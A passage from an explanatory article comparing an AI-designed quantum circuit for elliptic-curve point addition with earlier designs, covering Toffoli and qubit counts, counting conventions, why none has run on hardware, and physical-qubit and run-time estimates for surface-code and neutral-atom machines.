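Claude's product is about 15 times lower than Luo and colleagues', but about 40% higher than that of Schrottenloher's circuit with fewer gates. If an attack made 32 additions instead of 28, the estimates for the Google and Schrottenloher circuits would be even lower. On the measure that guided Claude's search, Claude's circuit scores worse than every other design in the table except the one it is usually compared with. Other divsteps designs, which store more branches and use fewer gates, may score better.

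The ECDSA.Fail figure follows a different convention, since it averages over measurement results. Even if every Toffoli gate in the competition circuit ran only half the time, the full count would be 2.6 million and the product about 3.0 billion, which is still lower than Claude's.

Without the competition entry, the first six circuits in the table are all on the trade-off frontier, because each one, in order of qubit count, uses more qubits but fewer gates than the last. The competition entry uses fewer qubits and fewer gates than any of the four Google and Schrottenloher circuits, so adding it removes them from the frontier. Claude's circuit stays on the frontier because it needs 216 fewer qubits than the competition entry.

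Claude's 935-qubit circuit is at a sharp bend in the frontier, beyond which extra qubits save far fewer Toffoli gates. Going from 835 qubits to 935 removes about 65 million Toffoli gates, or 650,000 per extra qubit. Going from 935 to Schrottenloher's 1,192 removes another 1.6 million, or about 6,300 per extra qubit. A machine with 1,000 logical qubits could run only the first two circuits in the table, so choosing Claude's would reduce the Toffoli count 17-fold. A machine with 1,500 could also run Schrottenloher's circuit, which needs fewer Toffoli gates, so its owner would have no reason to choose either of the first two.

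None of these designs is likely to be the best possible. Formulas collected by Luo and colleagues give about 2,320 qubits for a point addition in a 2017 design and 2,130 in a 2020 one, while the smallest ECDSA.Fail entry needed 813. Luo and colleagues also listed the automated design of arithmetic circuits by AI as an open question. They suggested giving a search program techniques such as register sharing as ready-made modules, whereas Claude's largest saving came from changing the underlying algorithm.

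### Did everyone count in the same way?

The circuit of Luo and colleagues is correct on every input, while Claude's may fail on up to 20 in 100,000 test inputs. That makes the 17-fold comparison slightly unfair. To guarantee a right answer every time, Luo and colleagues run

$$4\lceil cn \rceil \text{ steps}, \qquad c = \frac{3}{\log_2(2+\sqrt{3})} \approx 1.58,$$

which comes to 1,620 at 256 bits. The older design they built on assumed a limit of $4.5n$, or 1,152 steps, which they show to be too low for some inputs. Suppose a permitted failure rate let them stop at 1,152 after all, and the gate count fell in proportion. They would save 29%, and Claude's advantage would shrink from 17-fold to about 12-fold.

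Other differences in counting tend to be smaller:

- **Parts left out.** Schrottenloher's own counts exclude the table look-up that a full attack needs. Including it would add roughly 11% to the Toffoli count of the circuit with fewer gates.
- **Missing scratch qubits.** Craig Gidney's 2025 design for factoring a 2048-bit number needs 1,399 qubits by its published formula. Li and colleagues point out that the formula omits 36 temporary ancillas, and that a simulation of the design gives 1,435.
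- **Rounded formulas for adders.** Gidney's convention allows $b-2$ Toffoli gates for each $b$-bit addition. Li and colleagues used it when comparing their own factoring circuits with his, and also counted every gate in the circuits they generated. The full counts were 1.0% to 2.4% higher. For their 2,433-qubit circuit this was the difference between 0.978 billion Toffoli gates and 1.001 billion, on either side of the one-billion mark in their title. Some of their larger circuits are below a billion by either count.

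Differences like these can't explain a 12-fold or 17-fold gain, but they might account for most of a 10% or 20% gain. A reader should want to see both circuits run through the same counter before believing a gain that small. The public evaluator makes this easy for Claude's circuits, but when an older paper gives only a formula, somebody first has to rebuild its circuit gate by gate.

The choice of baseline can matter far more than the counting rules, as a financial example in *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) shows. Sharma and Lau followed the approach of Gu and colleagues, using AI agents and a separate scoring program to design circuits for an "autocallable". This contract pays out early if three assets have all risen by 10% on certain dates, and can lose money if one of them falls by 30%.

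| Circuit for the contract | Toffoli gates | Logical qubits | Product, relative to the new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from an earlier pricing algorithm | 5,433,065 | 900 | 2,180 |
| Compares logarithms instead of prices | 16,810 | 556 | 4.17 |
| New circuit with the lowest product | 5,075 | 442 | 1 |

The first circuit uses an exponential function to turn each simulated return into a price and checks whether the price has crossed a threshold. The second takes the logarithm of the threshold in advance and compares the returns with that, which gives the same answer without any exponentials. This shortcut, which other researchers had already published, accounts for a factor of 523. The AI-designed circuit adds a factor of 4.17, bringing the total to about 2,180. Sharma and Lau report both comparisons, but someone who saw only the total would credit the new design with the shortcut's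 reduction as well.

A gain can also depend on the exact numbers in the task. When the researchers changed the assets' volatility and correlation, a direct transfer of one compact design needed 81,552 Toffoli gates, nearly five times as many as the circuit based on logarithms. A design made for the new numbers needed only 4,944. A saving measured on one task may therefore not carry over to a similar one, and using one of Claude's circuits with another prime or molecule would require counting the gates again.

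The elliptic-curve result was measured against strong older designs, because several expert groups had spent years working on point addition. Beating the best published design means less for a component that few people have tried to optimize.

### From a component to a whole algorithm

Suppose an algorithm has 10 million Toffoli gates, 8 million of them in one component. A new design cuts the component 12-fold, to about 0.67 million. The other 2 million gates are still there, so the total is 2.67 million and the whole algorithm has improved by a factor of 3.75. In general, if the component has a share $s$ of the gates, the overall gain is

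$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/12}.$$

| Component's share of the gates | Overall gain from a 12-fold improvement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 3.8 |
| 95% | 7.7 |
| 99% | 10.8 |

The qubit count may not improve at all if the algorithm reaches its peak in some other component.

For point addition, almost the whole gain carries over, because an elliptic-curve attack does little else. With Claude's circuit and the table look-ups, 28 additions take

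$$28 \times (4{,}006{,}673 + 196{,}608) \approx 118 \text{ million Toffoli gates}.$$

Luo and colleagues estimate that their own attack takes $2^{30.88}$ Toffoli gates, or about 1.98 billion, so the 17.2-fold gain in the component becomes 16.8-fold in the attack. The same attack with Schrottenloher's circuit takes about 58 million, so an attacker with enough qubits already had a better option by Toffoli count. Antipov's headline, which credits Claude with reducing the resources needed for code-breaking 17-fold, is therefore wrong about the state of the art.

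The effect of the decoder gain on the full algorithm is harder to judge, because the factor of 12 applies only to the most gate-heavy part of the decoder. If that part had 80% of the decoder's gates, the whole decoder would improve 3.75-fold. The full algorithm should improve by slightly less, since Khattar and colleagues describe decoding as the bottleneck of DQI for this problem.

In factoring, a large saving in one stage reduced the total gate count only slightly. The circuit that Li and colleagues redesigned does its arithmetic modulo about 20,000 small primes instead of one 2048-bit number, and each prime goes through four stages. They more than halved the gates in one stage, from 504 Toffolis per prime to 238, but each prime took 12,424 Toffolis in total, so this saved only about 2%. Cutting another stage from 1,183 to 653 saved about 4%. With a third change, the total fell by 7.9%.

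The largest reduction came from sharing each table look-up among as many as 24 primes, which Li and colleagues could not have achieved by improving any single component. Gidney's design looks up values separately for each prime. The number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates was 70% lower than in Gidney's best design.

Li and colleagues name several obstacles that make gains across a whole algorithm smaller and harder to reach. A search like Claude's does not face them when it works on one component. The algorithm's stages share scratch qubits, so improving one often doesn't lower the peak qubit count, and the change can leave phase errors for a later stage. Some overflows have a probability of about one in ten billion, too rare for random tests to find, so the researchers had to bound them mathematically. Checking every change against all 20,000 primes was also too slow,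 so the search had to test on a selection.

The gains from DeepMind's proved programs also vary widely by task. Kohli reports a 290-fold improvement for arithmetic, but only 8-fold for simulating photochemistry and 2.5-fold for simulating drug metabolism.

### Which results others have beaten

At least one of Claude's seven clear wins lasted only about a month. One of the eight tasks was to calculate an angle used in HHL, a quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd. The algorithm rotates a qubit by this angle, which depends on the reciprocal of a number in a register. In November, Sharma and Lau published a circuit for the task whose product is 28% below that of the best published circuit, with two fewer qubits. They also proved that its logical action is correct.

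Their circuit uses Booth recoding, a technique from ordinary processor design that allows negative digits in a multiplication. To multiply a number by 15, which is 1111 in binary, a simple circuit adds four shifted copies of the number. Booth recoding treats 15 as 16 − 1, so it needs only one subtraction. This familiar technique still saved 28%, which suggests that Claude's search had stopped well short of the best possible circuit, at least on this task. Claude's circuit is still an improvement on earlier designs.

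For point addition, entries in the ECDSA.Fail competition had reached a product less than half of Claude's by late July, before the preprint appeared. Claude's 935-qubit circuit still needs fewer qubits than the competition's lowest-product entries.

The factoring circuits of Li and colleagues use the file format that Gu and colleagues developed for storing circuits, but they don't compete with the circuits for any of the eight tasks. They show how quickly such records are now being broken. Li and colleagues compare their best product, 2.38 trillion, with 4.60 trillion for a concurrent factoring design by Sharma and Lau. Gidney's best, from the year before, was 7.96 trillion.

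The decoder may be the next part to improve. Reed–Solomon decoding for DQI is one of three problems in Google's public competition, which has a prize pool of $150,000. Khattar and colleagues say their runs with AI agents have produced significant improvements over the earlier published baselines in the competition. They have published only a hash of their best circuit for each problem, which commits them to a result without revealing it, and will release the circuits when the competition ends.

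## Why has none of the circuits been run on a quantum computer?

No existing quantum computer is large or reliable enough to run a circuit like the point addition. Gu and colleagues write that redesigned circuits are hard to check because testing a general quantum circuit directly can require either a simulation that uses exponential computing resources or "fully operational large-scale quantum processors". 林 describes the study's results as circuit designs and resource estimates rather than hardware tests, and adds that any benefit on a physical machine still has to be tested experimentally. Lack of access to hardware is unlikely to be the reason, since one of the four authors is affiliated with QuEra, which builds quantum computers.

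### How far short the machines of 2026 fall

The point addition needs 935 logical qubits, about 78 times as many as the 12 in the experiment by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase. *Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms* (Perlin, He and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment, which ran two small algorithms on Quantinuum's H2 and Helios computers, whose qubits are trapped ions (charged atoms held in place by electric fields). The algorithms were QAOA, an optimization method, and HHL, which solves linear equations and uses the angle calculation in one of Claude's eight tasks. At least one of the target algorithms has therefore already run at a small scale.

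The largest QAOA run used 2,132 physical two-qubit gates, according to Quantum.world, whereas the four million Toffolis are logical gates. Perlin and colleagues encoded each logical qubit in seven physical qubits, using the Steane code. A CNOT between two logical qubits takes seven physical CNOTs, one for each matching pair of physical qubits, and preparing and checking the logical qubits takes more. The 2,132 physical gates could therefore have performed at most 304 logical CNOTs. A logical Toffoli gate also needs magic states.

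Errors are an even bigger obstacle than the number of qubits. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Rehman, 2026) reports another computation on Helios, which Quantinuum announced in December 2026. The computation joined two error-correcting codes, one of which stores eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. In a separate benchmark, correcting errors during the run lowered the logical error rate from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations, or about one error every 139 layers.

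If the point addition's Toffoli gates ran one after another and each took one such layer, a single run would average about 28,800 errors, so the error rate would have to be about 29,000 times lower to average one. This estimate is rough. Running some gates in parallel would reduce the number of layers, but a Toffoli gate usually takes several layers, and a machine with 935 logical qubits has many more places for errors to occur than a small benchmark.

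The December computation also included seven steps in which a measurement result determined the next operation. Each T gate made from a magic state requires a similar step, and the point addition would need about 16 million such steps.

Without error correction, errors would ruin the circuit's output, even though some computers have enough physical qubits to run it. Anthropic puts the largest machines in the thousands of qubits. If each Toffoli takes six two-qubit gates, the Toffolis alone would need 24 million. At one error per thousand gates, a run would have about 24,000 errors, and its output would be indistinguishable from random bits.

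### The older designs were not run either

Designing circuits for machines that do not exist is normal in this field. Jang and colleagues explain that researchers estimate the resources for a quantum attack on a cipher by building the cipher's circuit and counting its qubits, Toffoli gates and Toffoli depth, none of which requires a quantum computer. Shirobokov, Kohli and colleagues describe one advantage of computer-checked proofs as letting researchers design algorithms that "today's classical and quantum computers cannot test".

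The older point additions are also too big for any current machine, since even the compact design by Luo and colleagues needs 835 logical qubits. Both sides of the comparison are therefore logical counts for circuits that have not been run. The results for the other tasks are ratios of logical counts too.

To measure a 17-fold gain on hardware, researchers would have to run both Claude's circuit and the older one on the same machine, and the older one would be much harder to run. Running Claude's circuit alone would not have improved the comparison.

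### What a run would test

A circuit is a list of gates, and whether it computes the right function can be checked mathematically. Running the circuit would mainly show whether a particular machine can carry it out. First, a compiler has to translate the gates into operations the machine can perform and choose a physical location for each qubit. Then the machine has to prepare magic states, correct errors and act on measurement results in time. A successful run would be good evidence that these steps work together, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the fault could lie in the design, the compiler or the hardware.

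Repeating the run would help distinguish noise from an error in the circuit. Noise varies between runs, so a reliable machine would usually get a given input right on a second or third attempt. If the circuit itself wrote the wrong output bits for that input, the error would recur every time.

Sign errors would be harder to find on a quantum computer, because the output bits do not reveal them. The experimenters would have to prepare two inputs in superposition and make them interfere. The evaluator stores the sign along with the bits.

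The evaluator's kind of simulation also allows more control than real hardware. When a circuit clears an ancilla by measurement, a quantum computer returns a random result that nobody can choose. Gidney recommends, in a post on his blog *Algorithmic Assertions*, letting test programs set the simulated results to guarantee that particular corner cases are covered. With 20 such measurements, a quantum computer would produce any one combination of results about once in a million runs, but a simulator could test that combination on the first run.

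The evaluator measures how often the point addition fails on random inputs, which may not resemble the inputs in a real attack, and it cannot test the attack as a whole. Running the full attack many times on a quantum computer would show how much the permitted failures matter in practice. An ordinary computer could easily check each answer by calculating the public key from the recovered private key.

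A full-scale run would also show how well the combined cost predicts the time and hardware a circuit needs, which testing on bit strings cannot show.

Hardware tests are more useful for designs whose performance depends directly on noise than for a list of Toffoli gates, whose correctness does not depend on it. A decoder that works well on simulated noise may do badly on a real machine, where errors can follow different patterns. Quantum.world reports that a Harvard-led collaboration received $12 million in federal funds to design error-correcting codes and decoders with AI, and plans to test them on quantum hardware.

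### From software to hardware: a search for Minecraft seeds

In *The Cost of a Real Grover Oracle*, Reeves, Sopkin and Searles (2026) did run a much smaller version of a circuit of this general kind on quantum hardware. Their circuit helps recover the seed of a Minecraft world, the number from which the video game generates that world. The seed determines where shipwrecks appear, so a player who has found several can use their positions to narrow down the possible seeds.

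The circuit is part of Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method that starts with every candidate in superposition. In each iteration, a circuit called an oracle works out where each candidate would put the shipwrecks, reverses the sign of any candidate that matches the observed positions, and uncomputes its scratch values. A second circuit then uses interference to make a match more likely to appear when the machine measures the candidates. If one of $N$ candidates matches, the chance of finding it after $j$ iterations is

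$$P_j = \sin^2\big[(2j+1)\theta\big], \qquad \theta = \arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Reeves and colleagues built two versions of the oracle. The original uses a general method for adding two registers, even when one of the numbers is a known constant. The improved version represents a number in the phases of a superposition, so it can add a constant using rotations by fixed angles, without a register to hold the constant. At full size, with 48-bit arithmetic, one use of the original oracle takes 467 qubits and 2,038,804 CNOT gates. The improved one takes 275 qubits and 48,896 CNOT gates, about 42 times fewer gates.

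Neither oracle was run at full size. A search based on six shipwrecks would take 18,198 iterations and at least 4.2 billion CNOTs for the oracles alone. A desktop computer checked all 4.3 billion candidates in about five seconds.

They instead ran a version with 3-bit arithmetic, which searches eight candidates for a single match. At this size, the original oracle uses 21 qubits and the improved one uses 15. The runs used physical qubits without error correction, on IBM's superconducting processors and on H2-1, one of Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines. The table gives the chance of measuring the right answer, including results from IBM's Kingston processor.

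| Machine | Oracle | No iterations | One iteration | Two iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect machine | Either | 12.5% | 78.1% | 94.5% |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | Original | 13.1% | 54.0% | 47.3% |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | Improved | 11.3% | 72.8% | 73.3% |
| IBM Kingston | Original | 12.3% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| IBM Kingston | Improved | 12.4% | 15.5% | 13.7% |

The improved oracle did better on both machines, so the lower gate count corresponded to a real advantage, but its size depended heavily on the hardware. After one iteration, the improved version found the right answer 73% of the time on H2-1 but only 16% of the time on Kingston, where the original version did barely better than guessing. In six further sessions on two IBM processors, the improved version always did best after one iteration, although two would be better on a perfect machine. Noise from the extra gates probably outweighed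 the benefit of the second iteration, but the compiler had also laid out each circuit differently, which may also have affected the results.

The compiler itself had a large effect. Reeves and colleagues compared three compiled versions of the same pair of designs in a single job on Kingston. The improved oracle's advantage was 1.4 percentage points in one version, 1.6 in another and 5.3 in the third. Neither the number of two-qubit gates after compilation nor the circuit depth explained why the versions ranked in that order. The 1.4-point advantage was not statistically significant by the researchers' test.

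These runs could not confirm the 42-fold saving at full size, because the saving grows with the size of the numbers. At three bits, a complete search with the original oracle has only about three times as many CNOTs as one with the improved oracle.

The small runs also failed to reveal a fault in the large circuits. An early version of the program that generated the rotation angles converted whole numbers into large decimal multiples of $2\pi$ before removing the full turns. At 48 bits, rounding errors could turn a rotation that should have been zero into a small unwanted one, or delete a tiny rotation that the circuit needed. At three and four bits, the original and corrected programs produced equivalent circuits, so the hardware results were unaffected. Reeves and colleagues found the fault by auditing the full-size circuits on an ordinary computer. They corrected the program and checked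 that all eight 48-bit test circuits contained exactly the expected rotations.

This audit confirmed the structure of the large circuits but did not test their answers. The 275-qubit Minecraft oracle does arithmetic with phases, which spreads an input over a huge number of basis states, so an ordinary computer cannot simulate it one bit string at a time. An ordinary computer can simulate Claude's point addition that way, even though that circuit has more than three times as many qubits. A full-size hardware run would therefore add more evidence for the oracle than for the point addition.

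### What a small version of Claude's circuits could show

Even a scaled-down elliptic-curve circuit is too large for the error-corrected machines of 2026. The formula from Luo and colleagues gives 46 logical qubits for their point addition with a 5-bit prime such as 17, if it still holds for numbers that small. The three-bit adder from earlier would come closer to fitting, since it uses at most nine logical qubits, plus those needed to prepare magic states for its three Toffoli gates.

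A successful run of the adder would be a useful demonstration that a machine can perform Toffoli gates on logical qubits, clear carries by measurement and apply the right corrections in time. It would add no evidence about whether the adder is correct, because a nine-qubit state has only 512 weights and any laptop can calculate them all.

Small versions of the circuits would be easier to run on physical qubits, but the results would favor the wrong designs. CNOTs cause many of the errors on a machine without error correction, and Claude's search didn't count them in its score. A circuit with fewer Toffolis but many more CNOTs could perform worse than an older design on today's hardware and still be the better choice for a future machine.

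A successful run at a small size would also be little evidence against faults that appear only in the 256-bit circuit, such as an error in a very long chain of carries. The full-size inversion fails on inputs that need more than 533 rounds, but a version for a tiny prime could easily include every round any input needs. Claude's first rules for recovering earlier branches worked only on small examples, so they would have passed a small enough hardware test.

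## What lies between a logical count and the cost on a real machine?

A logical count describes a machine whose qubits never fail. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) gives counts for an "abstract circuit model", which ignores the overheads of distillation, routing and error correction, and estimates a physical machine separately. In that paper's factoring design, mentioned at the start, 6,200 logical qubits become 20 million physical ones. The conversion depends heavily on assumptions about hardware. An attack using Claude's point addition could take 19 minutes on one imagined machine and 11 months on another.

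The worked example in this section assumes the following:

- The attack makes 28 point additions of 4,006,673 Toffoli gates each, one gate after another. Table look-ups, which would add about 5%, are left out.
- All 935 logical qubits are in use from beginning to end.
- The machine uses the surface code, and one physical operation in a thousand goes wrong.
- One round of error correction, in which the machine measures every check once, takes 1 microsecond (µs). A Toffoli gate takes 10 µs.
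- Hardware errors may spoil the attack 10% of the time.

### From a failure target to a code distance

The 28 additions contain 112 million Toffoli gates. Multiplying by 935 logical qubits gives about $10^{11}$ qubit-steps, where a qubit-step is one logical qubit over the duration of one Toffoli gate. To keep the chance that the whole run fails to at most 10%, the chance of an error can be about $10^{-12}$ per qubit-step. Each step lasts ten rounds, so the chance of an error can be about $10^{-13}$ per round.

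The 10% failure target is a choice, and a much stricter one would be wasteful because an attacker can easily check the answer and try again. At a 10% failure rate, the attacker needs 1.11 runs on average. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) chose an error rate of $10^{-15}$ per logical qubit per round for his factoring design. About 93.3% of runs would then finish without a logical error, and he lengthened his time estimate to allow for the runs that don't.

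The next step is to choose a code strong enough to meet the allowance. The distance $d$ of a code is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the stored information without failing any check. The decoder, the program that works out which errors occurred, can be fooled by about half that many. The standard formula for the surface code is therefore

$$p_L \approx A\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{th}}}\right)^{(d+1)/2}.$$

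Here $p_L$ is the chance of a logical error per logical qubit per round, and $p$ is the error rate of physical operations. The threshold $p_{\text{th}}$ is the physical error rate below which a larger code gives better protection, usually about 1%. $A$ is a constant, usually about 0.1. With $p$ at 0.1% and the threshold at 1%, the fraction in brackets is one-tenth, so raising the distance by 2 makes logical errors ten times rarer.

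At distance 23 the formula gives an error rate of exactly $10^{-13}$, and the run on 935 qubits would have a 9.96% chance of failing. The formula is fairly cautious, since it gives $10^{-14}$ at distance 25, where Gidney's projections give $10^{-15}$.

### Physical qubits, factories and routing

A surface-code logical qubit occupies a square patch of physical qubits. Gidney allows $2(d+1)^2$ physical qubits per patch at code distance $d$, or 1,152 at distance 23, so the 935 logical qubits would take up 1.08 million physical qubits.

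The machine also has to make magic states, and these need an error budget of their own. At four T states per Toffoli, the attack uses 449 million. Even if only one in a billion were faulty, a run would contain 0.45 faulty states on average, far too many for a 10% target. Gidney's factories therefore take eight T states with an error rate $q$ of $10^{-7}$ and distil them into one $|CCZ\rangle$ state with an error rate of

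$$28q^2 = 2.8 \times 10^{-13}.$$

At that rate, faulty magic states would cause about one attack in 32,000 to fail. Mehta and colleagues found that cultivation needs extra resources in practice, and accepting T states of this quality also avoids most of them.

Each factory makes a state every 150 rounds and covers 12 patches, a sixth of the area of an earlier factory that Gidney and Fowler described in *Efficient magic state factories with a catalyzed |CCZ⟩ to 2|T⟩ transformation*. The earlier factory makes a state about every 138 rounds at distance 25. Supplying one state every 10 rounds takes 15 of the smaller factories, or 180 patches.

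Routing also needs space. Patches interact through lattice surgery, which temporarily joins them and measures them together, so distant patches need a free path between them. Gidney sets aside three patches of workspace for every four in a factory. The same ratio here adds 135 patches, for a total of 1,250.

Errors in these extra patches can also ruin the run, so the error budget must include them. With 1,250 patches, the failure chance at distance 23 rises to 13%, above the limit. Distances in this formula go up in steps of 2, so the machine needs distance 25. There, the failure chance falls to 1.4%, each patch grows to 1,352 physical qubits, and the total comes to 1.69 million. If two physical operations in a thousand went wrong instead of one, the machine would need distance 35 and be nearly twice as large.

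A better layout would need far fewer physical qubits. Most logical qubits are idle at any given moment, and Gidney packs idle ones more densely by adding a second layer of checks across many patches. An idle logical qubit then takes 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352. If 800 of the 935 logical qubits could be stored this way, the total would fall to about 950,000. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* also uses dense storage, and estimates that Google's attack circuits, which have more logical qubits than Claude's, would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. The 1.69 million figure is best read as a simple sum for comparing circuits, not as the size of the smallest machine that could do the job.

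### How fast can a Toffoli gate go?

A Toffoli gate made from a magic state involves measurements whose results determine what the machine must do next. Physical errors can corrupt those results, so the decoder must interpret them first. The reaction time is the delay between a measurement and the operation that depends on it, including the time to read the qubits, decode the results and send new instructions. A standard assumption for superconducting machines is 10 µs. In a chain of gates that depend on one another, each gate adds at least one reaction time, however many qubits the machine has.

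The decoder must also keep pace with the checks. If it takes longer than 1 µs to process each 1 µs round, a backlog builds up and the delays keep growing. Cultivation also requires the decoder to decide quickly whether each new magic state is good enough to keep. Mehta and colleagues developed a method for this that takes less than twice as long as the calculation used in earlier simulations.

At 10 µs per Toffoli, the attack takes 19 minutes. This assumes that reaction time is the only limit, and other assumptions about the same kind of hardware give longer times:

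| Assumption | Time per Toffoli | Time for 112 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time only | 10 µs | 19 minutes |
| Reaction time plus the 50% overhead in Google's estimate | 15 µs | 28 minutes |
| One lattice-surgery step at distance 25 | 25 µs | 47 minutes |
| Gidney's allowance for a complete 33-bit addition | 62.5 µs | 1 hour 57 minutes |

The last row is the slowest because an adder has to clear its carries as well as consume magic states. Its 32 Toffoli gates consume states for 800 µs. Gidney allows another 800 µs for clearing the carries and rounds the total up to 2 milliseconds. Clearing the carries uses no Toffolis, so a Toffoli count leaves out that time.

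### Three designs on a fast machine and a slow one

The competition circuit that Long and colleagues adapted for a full attack has fewer gates and more qubits. It needs 1,162 logical qubits and an average of 1,684,161 Toffoli gates per point addition. The compact circuit by Luo and colleagues uses fewer qubits but more gates. The table compares all three circuits under the same assumptions, with 15 factories and the same workspace for each.

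| Point addition | Logical qubits | Toffolis in 28 additions | Distance | Physical qubits | Time at 10 µs | Time at 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | 1.93 billion | 27 | 1.80 million | 5.4 hours | 22 days |
| Claude | 935 | 112 million | 25 | 1.69 million | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| Long and colleagues, adapted | 1,162 | 47 million | 23 | 1.70 million | 8 minutes | 13 hours |

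The last column describes a machine with the same layout that runs 100 times slower, with rounds of 100 µs and Toffoli gates of 1 millisecond (ms). It needs the same number of physical qubits because the error budget depends on the number of rounds, not their length.

The circuit with the fewest logical qubits needs the most physical qubits, because it runs so long that every logical qubit needs stronger protection against errors. The other two circuits need almost the same number of physical qubits, so the competition circuit looks better than Claude's on both fast and slow surface-code machines because it finishes in less than half the time. But the near tie in qubits depends partly on rounding. If the attacker accepted a 14% failure rate, Claude's circuit could use code distance 23 and would need 1.44 million physical qubits, 15% fewer than the competition circuit. The competition circuit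 also gives wrong answers on more inputs.

The difference between 8 and 19 minutes could matter to an attacker who must finish before Bitcoin records a transaction, which takes about 10 minutes on average. Google's researchers point out that an attacker could do half the computation in advance and finish it once the public key appears. That would leave about 4 minutes of work with the competition circuit and 9 with Claude's. On the slower machine, the attack would take hours with either circuit.

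Anthropic suggests that savings like Claude's could bring practical quantum computers "sooner than previously anticipated". For point addition, the table only modestly supports this. Claude's circuit has one-seventeenth as many Toffoli gates as the design by Luo and colleagues, but needs only 6% fewer physical qubits. The main benefit is a shorter run, which helps once somebody has built a machine of about that size.

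### Neutral atoms and denser codes

Superconducting qubits are circuits fixed to a chip, and in the designs above each one connects only to its nearest neighbours. Neutral-atom machines hold single atoms in traps made of laser light and can move them around, so any two atoms can interact. But moving and reading atoms is slow, so a round of error correction takes around a millisecond, roughly 1,000 times longer than on a superconducting chip.

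Long-range connections allow codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a block of 4,350 data qubits that stores 1,224 logical qubits at a distance of up to 20. It uses fewer than four data qubits per logical qubit, compared with 625 in a surface-code patch of distance 25. The complete machine has 11,961 atoms, including a small processor, factories and the qubits used for checks. All three point additions would fit in its memory.

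The problem is getting at the data. Logical qubits in a block share physical qubits, so it is hard to operate on one without disturbing the others. The machine therefore moves a few logical qubits at a time to the processor, works on them and moves them back. Each measurement along the way takes $2d/3$ rounds, with $d$ now the distance of the processor's code. Cain and colleagues estimate that one Toffoli gate in an elliptic-curve attack takes the equivalent of 19 such measurements, so at distance 20 the time per Toffoli is

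$$19 \times \frac{2 \times 20}{3} \approx 253 \text{ rounds}.$$

With rounds of 1 ms, this is a quarter of a second per Toffoli. The slow machine in the last table, at 1 ms per Toffoli, is about 250 times faster. If the estimate holds for other circuits, the attack would take 329 days with Claude's circuit, 138 days with the adapted competition circuit and 15 years with the one by Luo and colleagues.

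Using fewer gates is clearly better on this machine. The competition circuit's 227 extra logical qubits fit into space the memory block already has, so they need no extra atoms, and the circuit runs in less than half the time.

The error budget also differs, because it applies to the whole block. Cain and colleagues estimate that, at a physical error rate of 0.1%, the chance that any logical qubit in their larger memory block (distance up to 24) fails is about $10^{-11}$ per round. Claude's attack would last 28 billion rounds, so it would fail about 25% of the time. Lowering the physical error rate to about 0.09% would reduce this to 10%, because the block's error rate falls very steeply as the physical error rate falls.

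More atoms would make the machine faster. Cain and colleagues estimate that an elliptic-curve attack based on one of Google's circuits would take 264 days on the 11,961-atom machine and about 10 days on one with 26,000 atoms, which could run up to 130 Toffoli gates at once. They call the 10-day estimate preliminary. Both estimates assume that each round takes 1 ms, but a recent experiment on a smaller system needed several milliseconds.

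Denser codes could shrink superconducting machines as well. According to Google's researchers, one family of these codes could reduce their estimate from half a million physical qubits to around 100,000. Each qubit would need connections to seven others, some far away on the chip. Nobody had demonstrated this in a superconducting device when the researchers published in spring 2026. They consider the larger machine, with its simpler wiring, more feasible to build.

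These codes are improving quickly. *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a family of codes from Caltech and the company Oratomic that stores 195 logical qubits in 975 data qubits. Five blocks, with 4,875 data qubits in total, would hold all the logical qubits in Claude's circuit. Simulations of 15 billion logical operations on these codes produced two failures. This is encouraging because the simulations tested operations as well as storage, but two failures are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

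### When a lower combined cost carries over

In the simplest case, a circuit runs its gates one after another on a fixed machine, and removing a tenth of the Toffoli gates shortens the run by about a tenth. Fu and Shang found roughly this when they put rotations that need fewer Toffoli gates into a published simulation of FeMoco, the iron–molybdenum cluster in a nitrogen-fixing enzyme. The estimated run time fell from 8.71 hours to 7.81.

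Factoring shows how far a logical count can diverge from a physical one. Between the 2019 design by Gidney and Ekerå and Gidney's 2025 design, the number of logical qubits fell from about 6,200 to 1,400, while the Toffoli count rose from 2.6 billion to 6.5 billion. The product of the two therefore fell by a factor of only 1.8. The number of physical qubits fell by a factor of 22, largely because of denser storage and smaller factories, which a logical count doesn't include. The newer design would also take about five days to run instead of eight hours.

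A circuit that ranks worse on logical counts can finish sooner on a real machine if it runs more gates in parallel. At 256 bits, the carry-by-carry adder described earlier must run at least 256 Toffoli gates in sequence. An adder that works out the carries in a branching pattern needs only about 32 layers of gates, but it uses extra scratch qubits, so a search based on the combined cost would tend to reject it. Cain and colleagues use such adders in their 26,000-atom design, which has about twice as many atoms as the serial design but runs about 26 times faster.

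The effect of a saving also depends on how much of the machine the magic-state factories occupy. Google's researchers calculate that finishing an attack in 9 minutes would require about 25,000 physical qubits for magic states on a machine with 1 µs rounds, but 2.5 million on one with 100 µs rounds. The rest of the machine needs about half a million in either case. On the slower machine, halving the number of logical qubits would remove at most 8% of the physical qubits, whereas halving the Toffoli count would remove about 42%, even though either change halves the combined cost. On the faster machine, halving the logical qubits would remove nearly half of the physical qubits.

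The combined cost counts idle and busy qubits equally. But with Gidney's layout, removing 100 idle logical qubits saves 43,000 physical qubits, while removing 100 busy ones saves 135,000.

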